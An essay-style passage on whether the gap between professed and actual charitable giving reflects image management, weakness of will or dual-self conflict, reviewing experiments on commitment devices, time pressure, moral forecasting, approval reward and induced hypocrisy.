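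Another commenter suggested that people with a single set of preferences can still fail to get what they want because they calculate badly. He imagined hungry rats separated from their food by an electrified floor. A clever rat crosses at once, because it will have to cross eventually. A duller one waits until its hunger hurts as much as the shock would. The dullest notices that stepping on the floor always adds a shock to its hunger, so it stays put and starves. All three rats want to avoid both pain and hunger, but a strict believer in revealed preference would have to say that the last one preferred to starve.

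Alexander's argument works well when an observer knows only that the woman says 10%, believes it and gives 1%, because every reading can explain those facts. But the readings give different causes for them, and an experimenter can change one cause without changing the others. Even if pjeby is right that she has one set of preferences, the image-management reading implies that *v* is small and *w* is large. The weakness-of-will reading implies that she values the gift highly but doesn't choose accordingly. The dual-self reading implies that she weighs things differently when she plans and when she pays. An experimenter could test these claims by hiding her donations or moving the date of payment.

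### What each reading predicts

The table compares what the woman should do under each reading, assuming that the audience for her image is other people.

| Change in her situation | Image management | Weakness of will | Dual self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can see what she gives | She gives less | Little change | Little change |
| Someone privately offers her a binding standing order | She declines | She accepts if she expects to fail | She accepts if the planner decides and expects the doer to resist |
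| She can agree now and pay later | She agrees more often, because the credit comes at once | She agrees more often, because the temptation is further away | She agrees more often, because the cost falls on a later doer |
| She has ten seconds to decide | Unclear | She gives less, if haste weakens self-control | She gives less, if the doer is the selfish one |
| She fails and nobody knows | No remorse | Remorse | Remorse once the planner looks back |

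The experiments by Batson and Dana belong mostly in the first row. The third row is the least useful, because all three readings predict the same thing.

If the woman is her own audience, much of the first column changes. She might sign a contract in secret to feel like someone who means what she says, and feel guilty in secret for the same reason. She would then behave much like a weak-willed person in every row. One possible way to tell the two readings apart is to see whether she wants to know what her money achieves. Suppose she hears a rumour that her charity has been stealing donations. If she cares about the poor, she should want to find out whether it is true, but if she only wants to feel generous, she has a reason not to ask.

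The last two columns are hard to tell apart. They differ mainly in what the woman thinks as she orders the kitchen. A clear-eyed akratic like Bratman's Sam would say at that moment that it would be better to give the money away, while a doer would say that he prefers the kitchen. So the assistant could ask her in the showroom. But a woman who has talked herself out of her resolution, which Holton also counts as weakness of will, would give the same answer as the doer. It isn't clear that any experiment could separate those two.

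### The market for self-control

Caplan treated commitment contracts as a test of his theory. Academics at Yale were about to launch StickK, a website where people could sign contracts to lose money if they missed a goal. In a 2007 Econlib post, he predicted that it would remain a niche service, because most people who say they want to change don't want to if it means being sober or hungry. By 2014, users had put about $17 million at stake, and StickK took credit for 2.5 million cigarettes not smoked, roughly what 340 people smoke in a year at a pack a day. On Econlib, Caplan called these results impressive for a start-up but an "abject failure" by national standards.

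Caplan also considered the guest blogger James Schneider's excuse for the low demand. Schneider argued that markets can easily help people do more of something, for example by selling gym memberships, but a shop can't help a smoker cut down by charging him extra, because he will buy his cigarettes elsewhere. Caplan answered that a contract can tie the penalty to a test, such as a weekly cheek swab for nicotine. Most people would call that intrusive, and he took such complaints as a sign that they don't care much about their problem.

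Alexander replied in a footnote that low demand for StickK supports the cynic only if the balance of power in the mind differs between deciding whether to sign up and deciding anything else. If some unconscious process can stop the woman from giving, it can also stop her from signing a contract to give. *Temptation, Welfare and Revealed Preference* makes a related point about economic models in which temptation creates a wish for commitment, arguing that temptation may instead remove the wish. This is presumably because someone who is tempted by a kitchen is also tempted to stay free to buy one.

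This is a fair reply on behalf of weakness of will, but it doesn't fit well with the dual-self models. In Fudenberg and Levine's model, the long-run self really does have more control at the bank in the afternoon, because the short-run self doesn't care about the evening. A woman who fits the model should find it easy to sign in January for March. If she understands her problem and still never signs, the model is probably wrong about her.

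A commenter on Caplan's 2007 post pointed out a more ordinary reason not to sign. These contracts offer no reward, so a sensible person signs only if the better chance of success makes up for the risk of losing money. Suppose a $200 penalty would raise the woman's chance of giving all year from 30% to 60%. She would still have a 40% chance of losing the $200, an average loss of $80. The 30-point gain is worth that only if she values success at $267 or more. Someone who wants to change but doubts that the contract would help much should turn it down.

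### Field studies of commitment

Researchers have offered commitment devices to people who might never have looked for one. For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered 710 clients an account they couldn't draw on until they reached a date or an amount of their choosing. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so the main difference was the restriction. 28% of the clients opened one. After a year, average savings among everyone offered the account had risen by 81 percentage points relative to a control group.

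Women whose answers to hypothetical questions showed more impatience about the present than about the future were especially likely to open the locked account, as one would expect if they knew about their own present bias. There was no significant effect for men. Ashraf and colleagues note that models of present bias, temptation and dual selves all predict a demand for commitment, so the result doesn't show which model is right. Self-control may also not be the only reason for opening the account, since locking money away keeps it from a spouse, or from a cousin who asks for a loan.

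The clients were choosy about how tightly to bind themselves. Of the 202 who opened an account, 167 paid a small fee for a locked savings box. Only the bank had a key, though clients could easily have broken the box open. Only two clients set up automatic transfers, although people in earlier focus groups had seemed to want them. Many clients rarely used the account the transfers would have come from. Still, the low uptake is relevant because the transfer is the closest thing in the study to the assistant's standing order.

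Smoking is a harder test, because a smoker can't say he signed up to keep money from his relatives. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, describe a contract that the same bank's staff offered to smokers in the street. A smoker who signed paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test. If he failed, the bank gave all the money to charity. Only 11% signed, which Giné and colleagues compare to the take-up of nicotine patches and gum. Those who signed deposited about $11 on average, or roughly a fifth of a month's income.

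Smokers who got the offer were about 3 percentage points more likely than a control group to pass the test at six months. They were also 3.4 to 5.7 points more likely to pass a surprise test at twelve months, when no money was at stake. But 66% of those who signed failed to quit. Karlan was president of StickK and Zinman was on its research advisory board, according to the paper's disclosure.

Caplan could point to the 89% who refused. The other 11% are harder for him to explain, because a fifth of a month's income is a lot to pay just to seem repentant to a stranger from a bank. Some may have signed under pressure and kept paying because a collector came every week. But that explains the results of the surprise tests less well, since by then the collector had stopped coming and smokers had no deposit to lose.

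People often break their commitments in other studies too. In *When Commitment Fails*, low-income people in the Philippines could agree to save regular instalments and choose their own penalty for missing them. Innovations for Poverty Action reports that 27% accepted the offer. Of those, 55% defaulted. People who seemed to understand their own present bias were less likely both to sign and to default. One explanation is that those who only partly understood it chose penalties too weak to keep them saving.

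Limits on phone use come closer to a private test. In a 2022 paper, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave about 2,000 Americans an app that let some of them limit their future screen time. Most of these people set limits that affected them, and they cut their use of social media and similar apps by about 16%, though nobody paid them to. No friend or bank employee was watching, so they had no apparent reason to impress anyone except themselves and possibly the researchers. However, the limits were free, and Caplan's argument is about what people will pay.

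### Commitment as a signal

People may also want commitment because it looks good. Exley and Naecker (2017), in *Observability Increases the Demand for Commitment Devices*, tested this with Stanford students who signed up for workshops at a public service centre. Students were offered a $15 gift card for attending and chose beforehand how much of the $15 to give up if they didn't attend. The person in charge always knew who came, but learned what each student had put at risk only in the public version.

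| | Private choice | Public choice |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 29 | 31 |
| Put some money at risk | 41% | 65% |
| Put all $15 at risk | 31% | 55% |
| Average amount at risk | $5.17 | $8.87 |

The sample is small. The difference in the share who wanted any commitment falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, while the difference in the average amount just meets it. The commitments didn't noticeably improve attendance, which was 52% in the private version, 58% in the public one and 55% among students who got the $15 regardless. When Exley and Naecker asked absent students why they hadn't come, the few who answered said they had been ill, had forgotten or were unexpectedly busy.

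About two in five students in this experiment risked money in private, which a theory based only on impressing others doesn't predict. But if the public figure is the right comparison, more than a third of the demand would disappear in private. So if the woman tells her friends that her bank will fine her for missing a gift, she may have agreed to the fine partly to impress them. A contract she tells nobody about would be better evidence of her preferences.

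### People who commit in both directions

In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2019), Carrera, Royer and colleagues found a more basic problem. They offered members of a gym in the American Midwest a choice between an unconditional $80 and $80 only if they went at least a set number of times in the next four weeks. Nobody could gain money by choosing the conditional payment, so it made sense only as a way to make oneself exercise. Yet 64% chose it for a target of 8 visits, 49% for 12 and 32% for 16.

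The researchers also offered people $80 if they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted. Some might really have wanted to exercise less, perhaps to get more work done. But nearly half of those who accepted a contract for more visits also accepted the one for fewer visits at the same threshold, and nobody can be using both for self-control.

Participants hadn't simply confused the two offers. Those who expected to make frequent visits thought they were more likely to meet the "more" target and less likely to meet the "fewer" one. Excluding people who failed checks of attention or understanding, or who chose a plainly worse payment, reduced acceptance of the "fewer" contracts only from 31% to 30%. Carrera and colleagues think people judge unfamiliar contracts with a lot of random error, and that some just like to say yes.

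Random errors don't cancel out when few people want something. Suppose 5% of people want a contract and everybody chooses wrongly 10% of the time. Then 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5% accept because they want it, and 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5% accept by mistake. The total is 14%, nearly three times the true demand. By the same arithmetic, most of the 11% of smokers who signed could have done so by mistake, although random errors don't explain why so many more of the smokers offered the contract had quit a year later.

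Another part of the experiment supports the same conclusion. Half of the participants saw a graph of their past visits, and in the later rounds they also learned that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. If people sign contracts because they know their own weakness, this information should have made them keener to sign, but they became less keen. This makes sense, because someone who learns that she often fails also learns that she would probably lose the $80 if she signed.

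But the gym members did want to change. Carrera and colleagues measured this by asking members how much they would pay to receive a bonus for each visit. Someone who expects to go eight times should value a bonus of $1 per visit at about $8 if she is happy with her habits. If she would pay $10, the other $2 is what she would pay for the bonus to get her to go more often. Errors roughly cancel out, because people can name too low a price as easily as too high a one. On average, participants would pay $1.78 for each additional visit the bonus produced.

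The assistant could adapt the method for the woman by asking what she would pay to receive a small bonus on every $50 she gives, and checking whether that is more than the bonuses she expects to collect. It would need to ask in private, and a high answer might still be partly a way of feeling generous. Even so, her answer would be better evidence than her signature on one contract. Her acceptance of a standing order would be convincing mainly if she had turned down a similar offer to make herself give less.

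### Promising to give later

People also promise more for later than they will give now. Anna Breman's *Give More Tomorrow* (2011) describes experiments in which charities asked monthly donors to increase their contributions. When the increase would start two months later instead of immediately, donors raised their contributions by about a third more. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia found the same pattern with a single small gift.

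Two different calculations could explain such promises. Suppose paying $500 reduces the woman's satisfaction by 10 units, and saying yes immediately gives her 8 units of warm feeling or credit. If she has to pay today, the total is 8 − 10 = −2, so she refuses.

With a present bias of 0.6, a payment next month feels like a cost of only 6 today:

8 − 0.6 × 10 = 2

So she agrees. Now suppose she has no present bias and cares only about how generous she looks. She gets 8 units of credit when she says yes and another 4 when the payment goes through and the charity thanks her:

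8 + 4 − 10 = 2

She agrees again, by the same margin. An observer who sees only that she promises more for next month can't tell which calculation she made.

Behaviour on the day of payment doesn't easily separate these readings either. A present-biased woman has already enjoyed the warm feeling of promising and now faces the full cost, so she would like to cancel. A woman who wanted credit for the promise would also like to cancel if no one would find out. Breman's donors mostly kept up their increased payments, but they gave by regular bank transfer, which took some effort to cancel. They may have continued as much because it was the default as out of generosity.

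A better test would vary who learns about the cancellation. If the woman cancels only when the charity can't tell, she is probably protecting her image. If she cancels at the same rate whether or not the charity can tell, but less often when she has to decide a month ahead, present bias is more likely. In other experiments, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia found that thanking people who had pledged made them less likely to back out. Thanking donors doesn't change the price of a donation or make them more patient, so this suggests that part of the motive is social. Donors may want to look good, but they may also feel they owe something to someone who has thanked them.

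### Deciding in a hurry

A central assumption of the generous version of the dual-self reading is that the doer is the selfish one, and time pressure could test it. If the assumption is right, people who have no time to think should give less. In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported the opposite. In their game, four strangers each get some money, often 40 cents, and decide how much to put into a common pot. The experimenters double the pot and divide it equally, so each cent a player puts in returns only half a cent to her, although the group as a whole gains. Players who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more than players who had to wait at least ten seconds.

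Rand and his colleagues suggested that people cooperate out of habit, because in everyday life they meet again and reputations spread, so cooperating usually benefits them. Given time to think, they notice that it won't benefit them in an anonymous game. If that is right, the woman's first impulse on seeing a famine appeal might be to give, and the planning part of her might be what stops her. An assistant that protected her plans from her impulses would then discourage her from giving.

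The finding didn't hold up well. In 2017, Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues published combined results from 21 laboratories that had repeated one of the original studies under a plan agreed in advance. Among everyone assigned to decide quickly or slowly, the hurried group contributed 0.37 percentage points less than the slow group. In the same comparison in the original data, the hurried group had contributed 8.6 points more.

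The disagreement came largely from people who missed the deadline. In the replication, 66% of the hurried group took longer than ten seconds. When the researchers excluded everyone who broke the time limits, as in the original paper, the hurried group contributed about 10 points more. But this compares the fastest third of one group with almost all of the other. People who can read the instructions and answer in ten seconds may differ from everyone else, for instance by being more trusting or having played such games before. Comparing the full groups avoids this problem, but it is a weak test of the effect of real haste because most of the hurried group didn't hurry.

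Reviews of many experiments have also come to different conclusions. Rand (2016) combined 67 studies that used time pressure and other ways of encouraging intuition or deliberation. He found 17% more cooperation when people were encouraged to rely on intuition, in games where cooperating couldn't benefit the player. Amanda Kvarven and colleagues (2020) combined 82 experiments with more than 29,000 participants and found a much smaller effect, and no clear effect once they excluded six experiments that had told people to rely on emotion.

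Hanna Fromell, Daniele Nosenzo and Trudy Owens (2020) studied simple decisions about giving money away, which are more like the woman's. Across 22 studies with more than 12,000 participants, encouraging people to rely on intuition had almost no effect on how much they gave. They also ran a new experiment to check whether haste makes some people more generous and others less, which would cancel out in the average, and found little sign of it.

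So the evidence supports neither a naturally generous doer nor a naturally selfish one. This is a problem for any account in which the woman's generosity depends on holding back a quick, greedy impulse. It is less of a problem for weakness of will in general, because she had months to think about the kitchen, and a ten-second decision about 40 cents in an online game is very different from that.

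### People who cheat less than they predict

All three readings depend on the assumption that people describe themselves as better than they turn out to be, but sometimes people behave better than they predict. PsyPost's *Are we more or less moral than we think?* (2011) describes a study by Rimma Teper, Michael Inzlicht and Elizabeth Page-Gould in which some participants took a maths test on which they could cheat, and others predicted what they would do in that situation. Those who took the test cheated less than the others predicted.

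In *Revisiting the moral forecasting error* (*Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, 2024), Bø and Sjåstad repeated the study with methods they had fixed in advance. They gave the same maths task online to members of the general public, with 1,839 participants in a first experiment in Canada and 1,381 in a second in the United States. Both times, predicted cheating exceeded actual cheating by about 0.7 standard deviations. An attempt to correct people's predictions made no difference.

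The result didn't extend to the "mind game" that Bø and Sjåstad also used in the first experiment, in which people choose an answer in their heads and later report whether they were right, so nobody can catch them lying. In that game, predictions and behaviour were about the same. Perhaps some of the unexpected honesty in the maths test came from a worry that the computer was keeping a record. That would be image management, but it would have made people behave better than they said they would.

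Predicting that one will cheat isn't the same as endorsing cheating, so the experiment isn't an exact reversal of the woman's gap. But it weakens a common argument for the cynical view, that whatever people say about their own morals is self-flattery. These participants made an unflattering prediction about themselves that turned out to be false. They still flattered themselves somewhat, because they predicted that other people would cheat much more than they would.

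The direction of the error seems to depend on what people are predicting. Gym members expected to exercise more than they did, while test-takers expected to cheat more than they did, possibly because exercise means repeatedly doing something tiresome, whereas honesty on a test only requires leaving the answer key alone. Giving 10% is much more like going to the gym. Still, the assistant shouldn't assume that the woman will always behave worse than she predicts. If she says she would probably refuse a neighbour who needed money for an operation, she may be wrong about that too.

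### Detecting conflict from choices alone

The evidence so far has included what people say as well as what they choose. Some economists have asked whether choices alone could reveal akrasia, which would answer those who doubt that words are good evidence. Sandroni (2011), in *Akrasia, instincts and revealed preferences*, extends the standard theory of choice to allow a particular form of akratic choice and works out exactly which patterns of behaviour the extended theory permits. He also states conditions under which observed choices alone reveal akratic choice. He concludes that this is consistent with treating akrasia as something evidence can support.

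The general idea is to look for choices that no single fixed ranking can explain. So far the woman's giving has satisfied the weak axiom of revealed preference. But suppose her employer starts a giving scheme with only two levels, $50 or $500 a month, and she picks $500. The next year the employer adds the option of giving nothing, and she picks $50. Both amounts were available in both years, so she violates the axiom by switching from $500 to $50 when an option she doesn't choose is added.

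A version of Fudenberg and Levine's model with rising self-control costs produces this result. As before, each $50 she gives reduces her pleasure today by one unit and is worth 0.4 units to her overall. The cost of self-control is now 0.04 times the square of the pleasure she gives up relative to her most tempting option.

| Options | Value of giving $500 | Value of giving $50 | Value of giving nothing |
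|---|---|---|---|
| $50 or $500 | 4 − 0.04 × 9² = 0.76 | 0.4 | – |
| Nothing, $50 or $500 | 4 − 0.04 × 10² = 0 | 0.4 − 0.04 × 1² = 0.36 | 0 |

When she has to give something, $50 is the most tempting option, and resisting it to give $500 is just about worth the effort. When she can also give nothing, giving $500 takes more self-control than it is worth, so she gives $50. In the simplest version of the model, the effort of self-control rises in proportion to the temptation resisted. Adding the option to give nothing would then make both gifts harder by the same amount, and she would still choose $500 over $50.

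An observer who saw these choices could reject the idea that she simply ranks $50 above $500. But image management explains the choices just as well as temptation does. In the first year, $50 was the lower of two options, so she could have given $500 to avoid looking mean to her colleagues. In the second, a third option made $50 a respectable middle choice, so she could give it without looking mean. Choices can therefore rule out a simple fixed ranking, but without further assumptions they don't reveal whether temptation or vanity explains them. An employer could help to separate the two by keeping everyone's choice secret.

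Letting people choose which options they will have may be more informative. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer built a well-known theory of temptation on this idea. If the woman would strictly prefer a scheme in which she could only give $500 to one in which she could give either $500 or nothing, then she thinks the chance to give nothing makes her worse off. Someone who was happy to follow her own choices could never have this preference, since she could ignore an option she didn't want.

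The theory is difficult to apply because it requires observing her choose between schemes while she isn't tempted. *Temptation, Welfare and Revealed Preference* questions whether anyone can do this and instead uses choices among delayed options, where temptation should be weaker. This approach is sensible for dessert or a lottery prize, but for charity it has the same problem as promises to give later, because delaying a gift makes it less tempting to refuse and also an easier way to look generous.

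### Which disagreements are about facts

If the assistant could run all of these tests on the woman, it might find that she gives the same amount whether or not anyone can see, and that she wants to know what the clinic does with the money. It might also find that every January she secretly asks for a binding standing order, having turned down one that would make her give less. If Caplan then said that she was only making excuses, he would be factually mistaken, as someone can be about whether a medicine works. Alexander's equivalence would fail in her case, because the cynic and the naive person would have made different predictions about what she would do in January, and only one would have been right.

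If she had instead stopped giving as soon as her donations became secret, refused every private offer to bind herself, and changed the subject when anyone mentioned the clinic's accounts, calling her weak-willed would stretch the term. Most real people probably fall somewhere in between, and tests like these could estimate how much of a person's giving depends on each motive.

Suppose that the first woman, the one who secretly asks for the standing order, begs the assistant to cancel it every March and regrets doing so by April. No further test will settle whether her request in March counts for less than her request in January. Economists usually decide which preference to use as the standard, then calculate the losses. Carrera and colleagues estimate that the contract for 12 gym visits made those who chose it worse off by $18.69 on average, and that present bias costs people $4.39 per visit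 on average. Both figures use people's long-run preferences as the standard, an assumption the researchers call common but "not uncontroversial". An economist who used people's preferences on the day instead could accept every measurement in the study and put the $4.39 at zero, because on that view someone who stays at home when she would rather stay at home has lost nothing.

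## Why people tend to endorse what others approve of

The January preference, which some economists take as their standard, is usually also the more respectable one. The woman endorses giving and regrets the kitchen. The reverse would be a woman who believes on reflection that she should spend the money on kitchens, but gives it to the poor each time and feels ashamed every April. Huckleberry Finn is a little like this, but such people seem rare. Psychologists call a desire ego-syntonic if a person regards it as her own and is content to have it, and ego-dystonic if it feels like an intrusion. People's ego-syntonic desires tend to be ones their friends would approve of.

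People also think well of the self that has these desires. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, asked 803 Americans to rate how morally good their own "true self" and the average person's were, on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, they rated their own at 82.8 and the average person's at 71.8. The participants were fairly ordinary people, so they probably overrated themselves or underrated everyone else. There are exceptions, such as the people who predicted that they would cheat more than the test-takers actually did. But on the whole, people seem to think they are nicer than their conduct implies.

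### Byrnes's proposal

Steven Byrnes, whom Alexander introduces in *Practically-A-Book Review* as a physicist, AI researcher and amateur neuroscientist, has tried to explain this tendency. His post *The Active Self*, from a 2024 series on how people picture their own minds, is about the feeling that something inside the head does a person's wanting and deciding. Byrnes also calls this inner agent the "homunculus". A commenter asked why people picture the homunculus as wanting what their best selves would want, when so much of what they think and do conflicts with that.

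Byrnes's answer, which he developed in later posts, starts from the idea that the brain has built-in rewards. Eating when hungry feels good, and pain feels bad. He proposes that one of these rewards, which he calls approval reward, responds to other people's feelings. If the woman tells a friend she admires about the clinic, she feels good if the friend looks delighted and bad if the friend looks disgusted.

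Imagining the friend's delight produces a fainter version of the same reward, even when she isn't there, and it takes only a slight shift of attention. Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if some people had 10,000 such moments a day, most of them too subtle to notice. When someone important to him compliments one of his blog posts, he gets an urge to reread it. He now thinks that when he does, he is enjoying each paragraph through that person's eyes.

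Approval reward applies mainly to thoughts about oneself. When a woman thinks "I'm the kind of person who gives to the poor," she is thinking about herself, which easily reminds her of how she looks to others. The thought "Marble would look good by the window" is less likely to remind her, because it is about a kitchen. Someone absorbed in chopping a watermelon has no such reminder.

Byrnes then proposes that a desire feels like our own when we like the thought of ourselves pursuing its object. If we like only the object, the desire feels like an urge. The woman likes the kitchen itself and the thought of herself giving. So she says that she wants to give but keeps being tempted, although both attractions come from the same brain. Byrnes thinks this distinction also predicts what people want to want, what they use willpower for, and what they would change about themselves if they could.

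In his example, someone enjoys both reading in bed and walking alone outdoors. If his friends admire outdoor types, he will complain that he missed his walk because he is addicted to a silly book. If they admire well-read people, he will complain that he was too restless to read.

A person's friends may admire unkind behavior. Byrnes points out that a bully may beat up a weaker boy to impress his friends and feel proud of it. On this theory, the woman endorses generosity because the people she looks up to admire it, and in another circle she might just as sincerely endorse ruthlessness. Other things besides approval, such as exhaustion, also influence what people endorse. An exhausted person can decide that he doesn't care about being his best self tonight, go to bed, and feel that the decision was entirely his own.

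Byrnes's theory differs from the view that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others. It doesn't need a special instinct for self-deception, which he considers implausible as neuroscience. The woman really finds the thought of herself as a donor attractive. Her mistake, if she makes one, is to assume that this attraction will be strong enough to make her give $6,000.

### A self-model under pressure to be consistent

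The reader was only partly satisfied. Byrnes had also said that people credit the homunculus with whatever goals they make plans for, and that they make plans for goals they like to think of themselves pursuing. The reader objected that this is circular. People could end up with almost any set of goals this way, so it doesn't explain why they usually end up with the approved ones.

The reader suggested another explanation. The brain's likes and dislikes may be inconsistent, while a person's model of herself is under more pressure to be consistent. Wanting a third drink at midnight conflicts with wanting a clear head at eight, so she leaves the desire for the drink out of that model. If the short-sighted urges tend to be the selfish ones, leaving them out will make her think she is nicer than she is. The reader added that people's thoughts about their own minds depend heavily on language,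 which may make those thoughts especially sensitive to what others would find acceptable.

This would explain why the woman disowns an impulsive purchase, but it explains less well why she disowns the kitchen. She planned it for months, and a policy of spending the money on herself is as consistent as a policy of giving it away. A patient miser could have a coherent picture of himself. The explanation therefore assumes that far-sighted desires are mostly considerate, and Ainslie's example of the man who controls his panic to carry out a revenge shows that they don't have to be.

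Byrnes's theory less easily explains people who keep values that everyone around them despises. He replies that such people usually get their norms elsewhere, perhaps from film characters, historical figures or an ideal of being unique. He may be right, but if imagined approval counts, the theory can explain almost any value.

The two ideas are compatible but make different predictions. Suppose the woman moved to a town where people admired shrewd investors and thought charity naive. If Byrnes is right, she should gradually come to see saving as her real aim and her donations as lapses. If consistency mostly determines which aim she endorses, the move should matter much less, because her plans would be as coherent as before.

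Neither idea has direct evidence of this kind. Byrnes says that science has not yet identified some of the groups of neurons his theory requires. He relies mostly on everyday observation. He also suggests that sociopaths feel little approval reward and that some of them seem to lack a firm sense of self, which fits the theory but is anecdotal. Both explanations are conjectures, though Byrnes's is more developed.

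### Wanting praise and wanting to deserve it

Even if Byrnes is right, the woman's endorsement may be sincere. A reward can shape what someone wants without being what she wants. A girl may start to enjoy arithmetic because her teacher smiles at her, and still enjoy it at forty, after the teacher has died.

Adam Smith made a similar distinction in 1759, writing that people desire "not only praise, but praise-worthiness". He thought only very shallow people take much pleasure in praise they know they haven't earned. Suppose a newspaper mistakenly lists the woman among local people who give 10% of their income. If she wants only approval, she should be delighted as long as nobody finds out, but if she has made the norm her own, she should be embarrassed and may correct the newspaper or give more.

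In an experiment the psychologist Herbert Kelman described in 1958, students heard a recorded speaker who came across as powerful, likeable or expert. Those who heard the powerful speaker agreed mainly when they thought he would see their answers. Those who heard the likeable one also agreed in private, but their agreement faded within weeks, while agreement with the expert lasted. All three groups took their opinion from the speaker, but only the first was pretending to agree.

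Many philosophers would add that where a value came from doesn't settle whether it is worth holding. Everyone learns values from somebody, and learning arithmetic through praise doesn't make the answers wrong. The woman can examine her reasons for giving on their merits, for instance by finding out whether the clinic cures anyone. Her desire for a kitchen also has a social origin, since she has seen the brochure and her neighbours' kitchens, and if social influence disqualified a desire, she would have very few left.

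The opposing argument is that the origin of an endorsement matters when the same process would have led a person to endorse almost anything. A teacher praises correct sums, so the praise guides the child towards the truth, but friends may praise whatever is in fashion. Byrnes's example of the reader and walker is worrying for this reason, because the same man with the same two pleasures gives opposite accounts of what he really wants, depending on his friends. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), raised a related worry about people who stop wanting what they can't have, as the fox in the fable did with the grapes. Huck's conscience is a still worse case, because respectable people taught him that he ought to betray Jim.

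The philosopher John Christman proposed a compromise in 1991. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she would not have resisted its development had she paid attention to how it formed. So someone could tell the woman that she cares about the poor largely because her friends admire donors. If she thinks about this and still wants to give, the origin of her concern is a poor reason to ignore it. If her concern disappears, it was probably only a way of fitting in. The test isn't perfect, because people also admire someone who stands by her principles, and that may influence her answer.

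Her friends' approval makes her endorsement weaker evidence of her true preferences than it feels to her, though I expect it is still some evidence.

### How a professed value can change conduct

In experiments on "induced hypocrisy", researchers ask people to argue publicly for something they already believe in, then to recall times when they failed to act on it. This tests whether professing a value is only a show. If it were, the reminder should not change what people do in private.

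Jeff Stone, Elliot Aronson and colleagues (1994) had students record a talk urging others to use condoms and then list their own failures to use them. Afterwards, 83% of these students bought condoms when given the chance in apparent privacy. No more than half did in the comparison groups, which did only part of the procedure or just received information. Chris Ann Dickerson and colleagues (1992) approached women leaving a campus swimming pool. Some answered questions about how they wasted water and signed a poster urging others to save it. These women then showered for about 221 seconds on average, compared with about 248 seconds for women who did only one of the two and 302 seconds for those who did neither.

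These were small experiments, but the general result has held up. In *Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy*, Priolo, Pelt and colleagues (2019) combined 29 published and nine unpublished studies and found that the procedure increased both people's intentions and their behaviour. Recalling past failures alone could be enough to produce these effects. The usual explanation is that people feel uncomfortable about the mismatch and act to relieve it, but too few of the studies measured discomfort to confirm this.

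A defender of the image-management reading could say that these people were only repairing their self-image, in which case any good deed might do. Stone and other colleagues (1997) tested this by letting some of their "hypocrites" choose between buying condoms and donating to a project for homeless people. Most bought condoms, although most were willing to donate when that was the only option, so they seem to have cared about correcting the particular failure. Still, buying condoms and taking shorter showers are small sacrifices, and the same procedure might not get $5,400 a year from the woman.

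Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, combined 116 tests and found that asking people whether they intended or expected to do something made them slightly more likely to do it (*d* = 0.24). The effect was larger for more socially desirable behaviour, which fits the idea that approval is involved. They found little support for the theory that people were relieving discomfort. So asking the woman about her giving every January may itself raise it a little.

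In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard argues that a person whose conduct doesn't match a professed value may still be acquiring that value. Someone who takes a class on classical music because she wants to learn to love it may fall asleep during the symphonies. It would be unfair to call her a hypocrite, and she isn't exactly weak-willed either, because she doesn't yet fully appreciate what she is missing.

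Callard says that such a student acts on "proleptic" reasons, which combine a motive she can already feel, such as a good grade or her teacher's approval, with the value of the music, which she can so far grasp only dimly. An ambitious person, by contrast, already understands what she is after. On this account, wanting approval can be a respectable part of learning to care about something. The woman may talk about giving 10% because she wants to become someone who cares as much about distant people as about her neighbours.

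This idea is attractive, but it could excuse almost anyone. An aspirant should show some sign of learning, such as reading the clinic's reports, spending time with people who give a lot, or finding after a few years that $600 no longer seems enough. The woman has given the same 1% every year. Unless she has come to understand more about the people she wants to help, it is hard to believe that she is still an aspirant.

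### Where observers see the true self

Observers also tend to identify a person with the desires they approve of. In 2014 George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe gave people short stories about someone who had changed, for example as a parent, a police officer or a person with a drinking problem. Some read that the person had changed for the better, and others for the worse. Participants were more likely to say that a good change reflected the person's true self than a bad one. In a second study, liberals and conservatives each saw more of the true self in changes that suited their own politics.

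Lee and Feldman repeated both studies under a plan that reviewers had approved in advance. The table gives effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of variation in answers that a factor accounts for once other measured factors are set aside.

| Effect | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Good, bad or neutral change, when choosing between "true self" and "surface self" | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Good, bad or neutral change, when rating the true self on a scale | 0.33 | 0.22 |
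| Match between the change and the observer's politics | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The original studies had 130 and 201 participants, so their estimates were imprecise. The moral effect shrank but remained large, while the political effect was much larger than it first seemed. On a nine-point scale, liberals gave liberal changes an average of 6.11 and conservative changes 4.89. Conservatives gave liberal changes an average of 5.57 and conservative changes 6.63. One of the "liberal" changes was from greed to generosity, so an observer's politics may affect how he sees the woman too.

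The pattern had exceptions. When participants had to choose between the true and surface selves, about 65% saw the true self in a change for the better in someone's drinking, compared with 35% for a change for the worse. But for a boss, about 44% saw the true self in the improvement and 59% in the deterioration. On average, participants also attributed slightly more than half of the bad changes to the true self.

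Lee and Feldman also asked how well each change fitted social norms. The answers correlated only weakly with ratings of the true self, at 0.15 for good changes and 0.21 for liberal ones, so they accounted for at most about 4% of the variation. Observers' own views of what is right seem to matter more than what they think society approves of.

A study in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) suggests that observers do not consistently side with reflection, as Frankfurt did, or with feeling. Some participants read about a man who felt disgusted by homosexuality but concluded on reflection that it was perfectly acceptable. Others read about a man who wanted to sleep with men but concluded on reflection that it was wrong. Liberals tended to see the reflective belief as part of the man's true self only in the first case,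 and conservatives only in the second.

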